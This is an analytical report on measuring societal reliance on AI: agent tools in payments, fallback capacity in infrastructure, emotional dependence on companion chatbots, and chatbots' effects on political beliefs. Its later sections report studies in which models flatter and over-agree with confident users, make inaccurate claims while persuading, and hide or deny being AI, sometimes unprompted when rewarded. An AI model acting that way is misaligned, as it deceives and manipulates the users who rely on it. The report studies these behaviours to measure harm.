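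AISI built the monitor as part of a collaboration with the Bank, and Stein says joint work with Bank staff helped make it useful to government. The data came from public sources, so the Bank does not appear to have contributed records of real payments to the published study.

The Bank was becoming more concerned at the time. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. In June, Reuters reported that Breeden thought it unrealistic to have a person involved in every action an agent takes (Seers, 2026).

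The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth of its surveys with the Financial Conduct Authority, provides more direct evidence of adoption. Business Quarter reported that 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms, with conditional autonomy at 22%, and with broad autonomy at 2%. These are shares of firms, so they don't measure how much money the agents handled. The Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in functions critical to the financial system was still limited.

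The number of payment servers had grown more than thirtyfold by then. The two findings are compatible because many of the new tools were for cryptocurrency and anyone can publish one.

Neither source shows how agents would behave together in a crisis. To study that, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on Project Logos, in which AI agents manage investments in simulated markets. Breeden's letter describes similar simulation work, which looks for the conditions in which agents herd, or make the same trades at the same time, and for ways to prevent this. The results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones that firms use.

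### From published tools to real reliance

A public tool makes society dependent on AI only if people install it, let agents use it for real work, and lose the ability to do that work in other ways. The study provides evidence only about the early steps.

Public listings omit the tools that companies build for themselves. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter, found that companies use internal MCP servers more than public ones. Stein therefore treats the number of tools as a lower bound. The percentages could be too high or too low, because private tools may do a different mix of work. If most private tools handle administration or finance, the true share of software tools is below 67%.

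The problem is worst in the sectors where AISI fears critical overreliance. Only 19 servers, with 199 tools, fell into the O\*NET domain for managing energy and power systems. This count provides almost no information about the systems that energy companies use privately.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time, while someone who adds a ready-made connector to a chatbot doesn't appear in the figures. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. IT tools made up about 80% of use in Smithery's records from January to August 2025, compared with 90% of downloads, which gives some idea of the bias. Location data exist only for some PyPI downloads, about half of which came from the United States. These data don't identify the hospitals or banks that AISI would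 want to study.

Even a widely used tool may take over very little of a person's job. For *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), the AI company Cohere collected 696,291 tools from public directories in May 2026. Like Stein, Cohere matched each tool to the closest O\*NET task, but it also assessed whether the tool could carry out that task from start to finish. Only 2.6% could. Many of the others did one small part of a task or provided information to a person who did the rest. Cohere found no tools for 419 of the 923 occupations it examined.

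The 2.6% may still understate how much work agents are taking over, because an agent can combine many small tools. It might do a clerk's whole task by using one tool to find an invoice, another to check the amount and a third to send the money.

The number of tools may be growing partly because they have become easier to make. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. If an agent can write a server in minutes, developers may publish thousands that nobody needs. Agents may eventually make tools as they need them, without publishing them, and Stein accepts that the method would then stop being useful.

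The count of payment servers can also miss payments that agents make through general-purpose tools. Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands and control a computer, received a payment rating of 0 because it has no specific payment function, but an agent could use it to open a bank's website and pay a bill. As agents do more through browsers, the count will cover less of what they do with money.

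Even complete records of use would not show whether an operator could manage without AI. Two phone companies might use the same agent equally often to redirect calls when equipment fails, though only one still has engineers who can do the job themselves.

### Measuring whether people could manage without AI

Fallback capacity is the ability to keep essential services running when AI fails or staff have to turn it off. Losing this capacity would turn heavy use of AI into critical overreliance.

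*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) examines the problem in US critical infrastructure. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, a decision that still exposes them to cyberattacks. In their view, operators should build in safeguards now, before AI is so embedded that changes become prohibitively expensive.

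To measure fallback capacity, researchers would first need a list of the functions that depend on AI, including AI inside products that operators buy from suppliers. For each function, the operator and its regulator would set a minimum level of service and the longest time the public could safely go without it. The operator would then remove the AI in an exercise and record what happened.

The most important measurements are how long staff take to restore the minimum service and how long they can sustain it. Suppose a phone network must restore emergency calls within 10 minutes and maintain them through a three-day AI outage. It fails if its engineers need 25 minutes. It also fails if they need five minutes but the only four people who know the procedure are exhausted after a day.

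The details would differ by sector.

| Sector | Work to take away from AI | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Forecasting demand and scheduling power stations | Errors in forecasts made by staff, and the reserve power needed to cover them |
| Telecoms | Redirecting traffic after a fault | Minutes until emergency calls work, and the share of other traffic restored |
| Finance | Approving payments and checking for fraud | Share of urgent payments completed that day, and fraudulent payments missed |

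Operators could run the riskiest exercises in simulators or on a small part of the network. Some exercises should be unannounced, since a team that has had a month to prepare will perform better than one on an ordinary night shift.

Switching AI off tests only one kind of failure. An AI system might keep running but give bad advice, either by mistake or because an attacker exploited a weakness in it, which AISI includes among its concerns about infrastructure. An exercise could feed false forecasts into a simulator and measure how long operators take to notice. The operators would then need to find out what the system had already done. TechTarget reported that joint guidance from US, British and other allied agencies warned of unclear event records when organisations use agents. If the records are poor, staff could take over a power network without knowing which settings the agent had changed.

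Results for individual companies could also make a whole sector look safer than it is. Ten banks might each pass a test by switching to the same backup supplier or calling in the same contractors, who could not serve all ten at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. A sector-wide exercise would reveal shared backups that separate tests miss.

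Finance is probably the easiest place to start. Breeden says that the Bank is working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational testing of the financial system, and that a group of authorities and firms has published two severe but plausible scenarios of attackers using new AI technologies. Adding the loss of a widely used AI provider would extend this work only modestly. Energy and telecoms exercises would be harder to stage but arguably more valuable, because a failure there can cut off power or water.

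AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, as Pendleton and colleagues point out. A power cut could therefore disable both the AI that an electricity company uses to restore supply and the phones its engineers need to coordinate the work without AI. At least some exercises would have to take away power, AI and phones at the same time.

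## Measuring emotional dependence on AI

Researchers studying whether people depend on AI for comfort and company have to separate use, reliance and harm. Someone who uses AI for emotional support might tell a chatbot about a bad day. They rely on the chatbot if they find it hard to cope without it, or turn to it in place of friends. That reliance is harmful if it leaves them worse off, perhaps because they lose sleep or stop seeing people. Someone can use a chatbot every week without relying on it, and reliance isn't always harmful, since most people rely on their friends without being worse off.

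AISI has evidence on all three, but it comes from different studies.

| AISI study | Use | Reliance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship survey | How often people turn to AI for support or company | Not measured | Not measured |
| CharacterAI outages | Not measured | Reactions when the service fails | Symptoms that users describe in posts |
| Trial of relationship-seeking AI | Set by the researchers | Sadness at parting, wanting to talk between sessions | Changes in mental health and loneliness |
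| Trial of personal advice | Set by the researchers | Whether people say they followed the advice | Changes in wellbeing |

### How many people use AI for support

AISI's best-known figure on the subject is that 33% of UK adults surveyed had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. AISI summarised this as "over a third", which is slightly too high.

The figure comes from a survey of 2,028 people who were signing up for a month-long experiment in spring 2025, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked how often they had used AI for "companionship, emotional support or social interaction", with seven possible answers from "Every day" to "Never". They recruited UK citizens aged 18 or over through Prolific, a website that pays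 people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race.

Random sampling error would be about two percentage points either way. Self-selection may cause more error, since people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month are probably more comfortable with AI than average.

Among those who had sought support or company from AI, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and only 5% had used products designed for companionship. That 5% is fewer than 40 people, or under 2% of the whole sample. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have used it this way.

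In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) report a similar percentage for a different group, based on a survey by the Oxford Internet Institute. AISI helped fund the work but had no role in its design, according to the institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

| | AISI | Oxford Internet Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Spring 2025 | December 2025 |
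| Sample | 2,028 adults from Prolific | 2,002 adults from Prolific |
| Kind of use | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction | Personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or asking for help with important decisions |
| Group the percentage describes | All respondents | Respondents who use chatbots at least weekly |
| Result | 33% | 31% |

Comparing the surveys requires converting the Oxford figure to a share of all adults. Enock and Margetts cite an Ipsos poll for the BBC in which 35% of people used these chatbots at least weekly. If 31% of that group seek personal support from chatbots, they make up about 11% of adults, and an unknown number of less frequent users may do so too. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples, but it suggests that the surveys' results differ more than they appear to.

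Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions. AISI counted anyone who had done this at least once in a year, and "social interaction" could include chatting to an AI for fun. The Oxford survey asked about deep conversations and role-play separately. But its question about personal support mentioned help with important decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to accept a job might answer yes in the Oxford survey and no in AISI's.

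Both questions may also miss emotional support that people did not seek. Shi and Fang (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that such support often arises by accident while people are using a chatbot for a task. A student who asks for help with an essay, mentions being exhausted and gets a kind reply might not remember this as emotional support. Shi and Fang think such moments matter because a good experience makes people more likely to choose AI over a person next time.

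Neither sample includes children, and online panels tend to miss people who rarely use the internet. In the Oxford sample, 89% of respondents rated their digital skills as good or very good. DSIT's public engagement survey for 2025/26 found that 59% of UK adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 8% of those aged 85 or over. An online survey can include the right number of older people and still overstate their use of AI, because it reaches only those who are already online.

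### What happens when a companion goes offline

A survey can't easily show how people would cope without a chatbot, because they may not know until they lose it. Outages provide a natural test because everyone loses access at once, for reasons unrelated to how they feel. By contrast, comparing heavy and light users can mislead because heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with.

AISI studied a Reddit community for users of CharacterAI, a service where people talk to AI characters. Over several days, it tracked the number of posts and how positive or negative they were. Users normally made about 33 posts an hour. During one outage on 10 June, posting rose to more than 30 times that rate, and negative posts increased sharply.

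AISI also found that many posts described withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. Some users wrote about losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities, and others asked for support. AISI did not report what share of posts described these problems or how it identified those posts. As of late October 2026, its blog listed no separate paper on the outages.

The size of the spike is weak evidence of dependence by itself, because when any popular service fails, people go online to ask whether it is down for everyone. To separate dependence from ordinary annoyance, AISI would need to compare the CharacterAI outage with an equally long outage of another service, such as an online game. The descriptions of withdrawal are more informative, but readers can't tell how common they were without a percentage.

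Users may be distressed by an outage even if they don't feel they have a relationship with the chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes people hooked on escapist role-play from those attached to a companion and those who can't stop asking questions. A CharacterAI user interrupted in the middle of an adventure story may be upset the way a reader would be if someone took away their novel.

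The forum also leaves out most of the people AISI would want to know about. It has about 2.5 million members, but even if 1,000 different people posted during the busiest hour, they would be 0.04% of the membership. Users who weren't bothered had little reason to post. The forum doesn't represent people who seek comfort from ChatGPT either, and they far outnumber users of companion products in AISI's survey.

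The adult surveys exclude teenagers, but some teenagers describe their chatbot use on Reddit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who tried to give up Character.AI and found it emotionally hard. One felt "really anxious every time I'm not online", but also felt bad while chatting because the bots were fake. Such accounts show that some young users are seriously dependent, but not how many.

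*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) improved on the basic design. It studied 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when companies changed or withdrew AI systems that people used as companions. For each, it used earlier posts and unrelated Reddit communities to estimate what users would have written if nothing had changed, then compared this with what they wrote. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately after the changes. For several outcomes, including suicidal expression and loneliness, the increase was larger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

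The comparison communities make this stronger evidence than a spike in posts. But Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access completely or had already drawn a documented negative reaction from users. This makes the average effect look larger than it would across all changes, including those that nobody minded. They also measured the language people used on Reddit, not clinical diagnoses.

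Their findings still have a practical use, since companies can plan most of these changes. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and pressure from regulators. The ban was meant to protect young people, but losing access distressed some of them. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they had warning that an AI interaction would end. A notice period and help finding other support would therefore add to a society's coping capacity, even if the number of dependent users stayed the same.

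### A month with relationship-seeking AI

Forum posts describe what some attached users go through, but don't show whether the AI's behaviour caused the attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested this by changing how hard an AI tried to form a relationship. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations towards a chosen behaviour. Turning the vector up made the model warmer, more humorous and more likely to claim feelings and life experiences, while turning it down made the model cold and formal.

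The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the AI, which differed in how strongly they sought or avoided a relationship with the user. They also assigned half to discuss personal and emotional topics and half to discuss UK policy. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and most of them talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers mainly compared people who had relationship-seeking versions with people who had relationship-avoiding ones.

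The relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood, and about 6 points higher on both sadness that the week's conversations had finished and interest in seeking AI companionship in future. The effect on reliance was smaller, just under 3 points. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice, so a high score does not mean that someone couldn't cope without the AI.

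Meanwhile, the novelty wore off. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

Researchers who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. A smoker may crave cigarettes while enjoying them less. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same pattern in each participant and found that 23% had become sadder at parting from the AI while rating it as less engaging and likeable. Relationship-seeking AI led to one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding AI. There was one additional case for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with relationship-seeking AI, compared with people who discussed politics with relationship-avoiding AI.

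The 23% figure depends on whether each person's ratings went up or down, so a small change can be enough to count, and the figure should not be read as a rate of addiction. Sadness at parting rose mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access to the AI, and many people with the relationship-avoiding versions showed the pattern too. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it was about 4 percentage points for relationship-seeking behaviour alone.

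The researchers also tried to observe attachment directly. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Of those asked, 44% chose to say goodbye, though some were probably just being polite. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

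This attachment did not come with better mental health. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. Relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference to their answers, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects. It improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

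People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a gap of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group had not got worse, while the politics group had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something more useful rather than do damage. This relies on the comparison with the one-conversation group, which was not randomised.

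Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting of 0.5, where 1 was the most relationship-seeking version, which put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models companies had released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model behaved like the version set to about 0.3, and models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year. If that trend continued, ordinary assistants would move towards the level that produced the most attachment in the trial.

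### Following a chatbot's advice

Reliance can also mean letting a chatbot guide decisions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial of this with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents.

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, had participants talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their choice of health, careers or relationships. A comparison group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to answer questions about what they had done and how they felt.

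Of the people who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better guide to the influence specific to personal advice than the 75.6% figure alone. Over 60% reported following even the advice with the most serious potential consequences, so people were not much more careful when more was at stake.

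Immediately afterwards, participants who had discussed a personal issue with the AI had slightly lower wellbeing than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In each group, roughly 6–8% of participants moved above a screening threshold for depression or anxiety. Without the hobby group for comparison, these increases could have been mistaken for harm from AI advice.

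In the trial, a second AI system checked each reply and blocked harmful ones, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants. Ordinary users may lack this protection. The trial also had no group that took advice from a friend or a professional, so it can't show whether AI is a good substitute for either.

Self-reports may overstate how much people act on what a chatbot tells them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants discuss a donation with an AI, with another person or not at all. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. Giving to charity is a different kind of decision from changing jobs, but the result is a reason to measure behaviour as well as ask about it.

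### Whether people want human-like AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also asked the public how AI should behave. *Should AI systems behave like people?* reports AISI's March 2024 survey of 1,583 UK adults, run with the polling company Deltapoll. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, so half the respondents saw each statement and half saw its opposite.

Most respondents (61%) opposed chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness, while 19% were in favour. They also opposed people forming relationships with AI, by 65% to 17%, even if it might relieve loneliness. In customer service, 68% wanted it made clear whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. They were more relaxed about figures of speech, and 52% had no objection to a chatbot saying it was "happy to help".

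These are opinions about what is acceptable, so they don't measure use, reliance or harm. They are compatible with the finding a year later that a third of adults had turned to AI for support or company, since someone might talk to ChatGPT about a divorce and still dislike the idea of an AI friend. Opinions may shift with experience. In the month-long trial, relationship-seeking AI moved participants about 14 points along a 100-point scale from seeing their AI as a tool towards seeing it as a friend. Repeating the 2024 survey would show whether the wider public is moving the same way.

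### Telling healthy use from dependence

Some studies reviewed by Do and colleagues found that AI companions reduced loneliness under some conditions, and others found that conversational AI eased depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes a study in which ChatGPT's voice mode reduced loneliness and emotional dependence, though the benefit shrank with heavier use. Other research links heavy use to more loneliness and less contact with people. Heavy use could cause loneliness or result from it, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

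AISI's trials suggest little lasting change in the average adult's wellbeing, good or bad, over a few weeks. They provide much less evidence about rare but severe harm. If no cases of a particular harm appear in a trial of 2,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, or 1,500 in a million users. The trials also excluded children and did not focus on people in crisis, who may face the greatest danger.

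Time spent with a chatbot is a poor way to identify people at risk of emotional dependence. Suppose two people each talk to an AI companion for an hour every evening. One does it after phoning a friend, sleeps well and barely notices when the service is down. The other has stopped answering messages from friends, stays up late to keep talking and has tried to quit several times. A survey that measured only frequency of use would put them in the same category.

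*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) makes a similar point about teenagers, defining dependence by what becomes less important than the AI. One user was giving up "sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". *Frictionless Love* (2026) applies six signs of behavioural addiction to Reddit posts:

- the companion dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour
- the person uses it to manage their mood
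- use increases over time
- losing access causes distress
- use damages relationships or personal goals
- attempts to quit repeatedly fail

Some of these signs are ambiguous, because a new friendship can also occupy someone's thoughts, improve their mood and take up more and more time, and most people would be upset to lose a friend. Harm to other parts of life and repeated failure to quit are much harder to explain as healthy attachment. AISI's outage study mainly captured distress at losing access, along with some reports of neglected responsibilities. Its companionship survey covered none of the six signs.

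A better study would follow regular chatbot users for a year and record their sleep, work or schooling, and time with other people. Researchers could ask a random subset of the adults to stop using the chatbot for a week, with support available, and compare them with those who kept using it. If the people who stopped felt better after a few days and saw more of their friends, the chatbot had probably been displacing something valuable. If they felt lonelier all week and found no other company, taking the chatbot away would not be enough to help them.

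## Measuring effects on beliefs and political information

Epistemic health is a population's ability to form accurate beliefs and to notice attempts to manipulate it. The two abilities don't always go together. People who suspect everything they hear are hard to fool, but they also resist accurate information.

No state AI institute appears to publish a score for epistemic health. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), a mostly AISI team, use the term in their study of UK voters, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They treat trust, political views and changes in extremism as broader measures of epistemic health, but do not combine them into a score.

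Their measure of extremism is particularly narrow. It counts only people who switched sides on an issue, so it would miss someone who went from mild to total agreement. None of the measures tests whether people notice manipulation. As of late October 2026, AISI had not announced on its blog a measure of epistemic health for the whole population. It has studied parts of the subject, mainly how far chatbots can shift opinions and whether people who use them to research politics end up misinformed.

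### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments in which UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still receive their full fee, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

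The preprint gives a total of 76,977 participants, while notes on the journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, give 42,357. The preprint's total may therefore count some people more than once.

Participants rated their agreement with statements of opinion from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then calculated:

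Persuasive effect = average final rating of the persuaded group − average final rating of the control group

Suppose the AI argues for a rent freeze. If the average rating is 50 in the control group and 59 in the group the AI tried to persuade, the effect is 9 points. Many people may have moved a little without crossing the midpoint, so this doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Across all the conditions in the experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points.

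The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, with open models | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
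| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. This difference had a larger effect than the predicted 3.2-point gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

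The researchers used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be the most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, as high as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government that watched only the largest AI companies could therefore miss a cheaply built persuasive system.

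Personal information did little to make models more persuasive, which is surprising given how much people worry about AI that tailors propaganda to each voter. Facts helped more, and models were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each extra checkable claim they made. Some techniques from research on human persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

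A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. The researchers did this follow-up only in the first experiment.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. Most of the conversation's effect therefore came from reading a good argument, which leaflets and newspaper columns can also provide. But AI may be better than people at conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

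### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims the models made. A language model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and its scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average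 conversation.

False claims do not seem to make AI models more persuasive. When researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model producing many claims may run out of reliable facts and start making weaker claims. If so, a developer could make a model more truthful without making it much less persuasive. People would believe fewer false things, but whoever controlled the model could still influence their opinions.

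### Voters who asked a chatbot

The persuasion experiments gave the AI the goal of persuading people, but most voters who use a chatbot want information. Luettgau and colleagues studied how many voters use chatbots for political information and what they learn. They surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters in the four days after the 4 July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters.

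AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes this as information "directly relevant to their electoral choice", which goes further than the survey question. The survey asked about "UK current affairs or political issues", including the election, over the previous four weeks, so asking a chatbot about a rail strike would count. When the same survey asked which sources people had used to find out about politics, only 9% chose AI chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. This may be partly because someone who had asked ChatGPT one question about immigration would not think of it as a source of news.

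To find out what people learned, the researchers ran a randomised trial with 1,147 other UK residents. Participants first rated 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Half of the statements were true and half were false. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The researchers used the other two topics to measure how much ratings changed without research.

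Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the other group. Trust in institutions, experts and the media changed by similar amounts in the two groups.

The trial did not establish that chatbots and search engines are equally effective, although the paper's title suggests it. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05, in the units of their statistical model, as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02 in favour of chatbots, but the plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.13, and showing equivalence would require the whole range to fall between −0.05 and 0.05. Doing the research had an effect of 0.26 in the same units, so chatbots could plausibly be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The trial is still good evidence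 against the fear that chatbots leave the average user worse informed.

The technology has also changed. The chatbots in the trial mostly could not search the web. Many search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so a repeat of the trial would partly compare chatbots with AI summaries.

### How both studies can be right

One study found that AI can change political opinions while making many false claims, and the other found that chatbots leave people better informed. The findings differ mainly because the studies tested different uses of AI. The AI had instructions to win an argument in the persuasion experiments but not in the main voter trial, where participants were trying to find things out.

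The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone can learn facts and move towards one side at the same time. If a chatbot arguing for a rent freeze makes eight true claims and two false ones, the user may learn more about housing and also agree more with the chatbot. An opinion rating would record the shift, and a knowledge test could record an improvement.

In separate trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive and found that its users' beliefs did not differ from those of people who used the ordinary version. But the instructions had the model argue for a randomly chosen side. If it convinced some people to agree with a false statement and others to reject it, the two shifts would largely cancel out in the average. The trials therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a company or a campaign pushed everyone in the same direction.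 Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the cancelling-out problem by measuring movement towards the position the AI was arguing for.

Persuasion can also be beneficial. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford calls the models' persuasiveness "a good thing", and a chatbot that uses sound evidence to talk someone out of a false belief improves epistemic health. To tell good influence from bad, researchers need to measure opinions and factual beliefs in the same people.

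### Chatbots that agree too easily

In 2026 AISI published two tests of model behaviour that could affect what users believe. One is about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user instead of engaging critically. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into 10 statements that had the same content but expressed different degrees of certainty, and gave all 440 questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

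Two AI graders scored each reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements scored higher by 24% of the scale. The models agreed most when the user sounded convinced, which is worrying because people who are sure of something false most need to hear a counterargument.

The researchers reduced sycophancy more by having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering than by telling the model not to be sycophantic.

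The scores are better for comparing ways of phrasing a prompt than for measuring how sycophantic a model is. The gap between the two graders' scores was almost as large as the gap between the most and least sycophantic models, and both graders were also among the models tested. The prompts covered hobbies, relationships and health, but not politics.

No users took part, so the test can't show whether agreement changes anyone's mind. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic models made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. In the voter study, however, a version of GPT-4o instructed to support users' existing beliefs left them no worse informed than the ordinary version did. That study did not report confidence separately, so it may have missed harm from unwarranted confidence.

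### Chatbots that don't admit to being AI

People may judge a message differently if they know a machine wrote it. *RealityTest* (2026) examines whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. In a UK survey for the study, 63% of 503 people said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service.

The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries scenarios such as a bank's helpline or a dating app, and asked what they would say to find out. 31% of the replies asked directly. Others asked personal questions ("Are you married?") or requested a video call, and 37% did not clearly probe.

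The researchers asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions while the models played roles in similar scenarios. Text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question affected the results more than the choice of model did. The models were also less likely to admit it in scams and other deceptive scenarios, where honesty matters most, than in customer service.

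Companies that deploy a model can easily stop it from disclosing that it is an AI. The researchers tested the best-performing models again with the added instruction "Never say you are AI", and disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from nearly 90% with no role or instruction to under 5%. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne separately tested eight models and found that all of them followed instructions to hide that they were AI. Seven also claimed to be human without such instructions when the task rewarded it.

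Even a model that always answered honestly when asked whether it was an AI would leave many people uninformed, because most people don't ask. A label at the start of the conversation would reach everyone, but dishonest operators would leave it out. People's ability to notice therefore still matters, and *RealityTest* cites a study in which listeners correctly identified AI speech only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% they would get by guessing if half the clips were AI.

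### From one conversation to a whole society

An average shift of 9 points sounds alarming, but most people never have a conversation like the ones in the experiments. A rough estimate for the whole electorate is:

Average lasting shift = share of voters reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

If a persuasive AI reached 5% of voters and moved them by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of that effect remained after a month, the average shift across all voters would be about 0.2 points. If it reached half of all voters, the average shift would be about 2 points. The share of voters reached is the least certain of these numbers. AISI says there is little evidence that anyone is using AI to persuade people maliciously at scale, and that it is unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a study.

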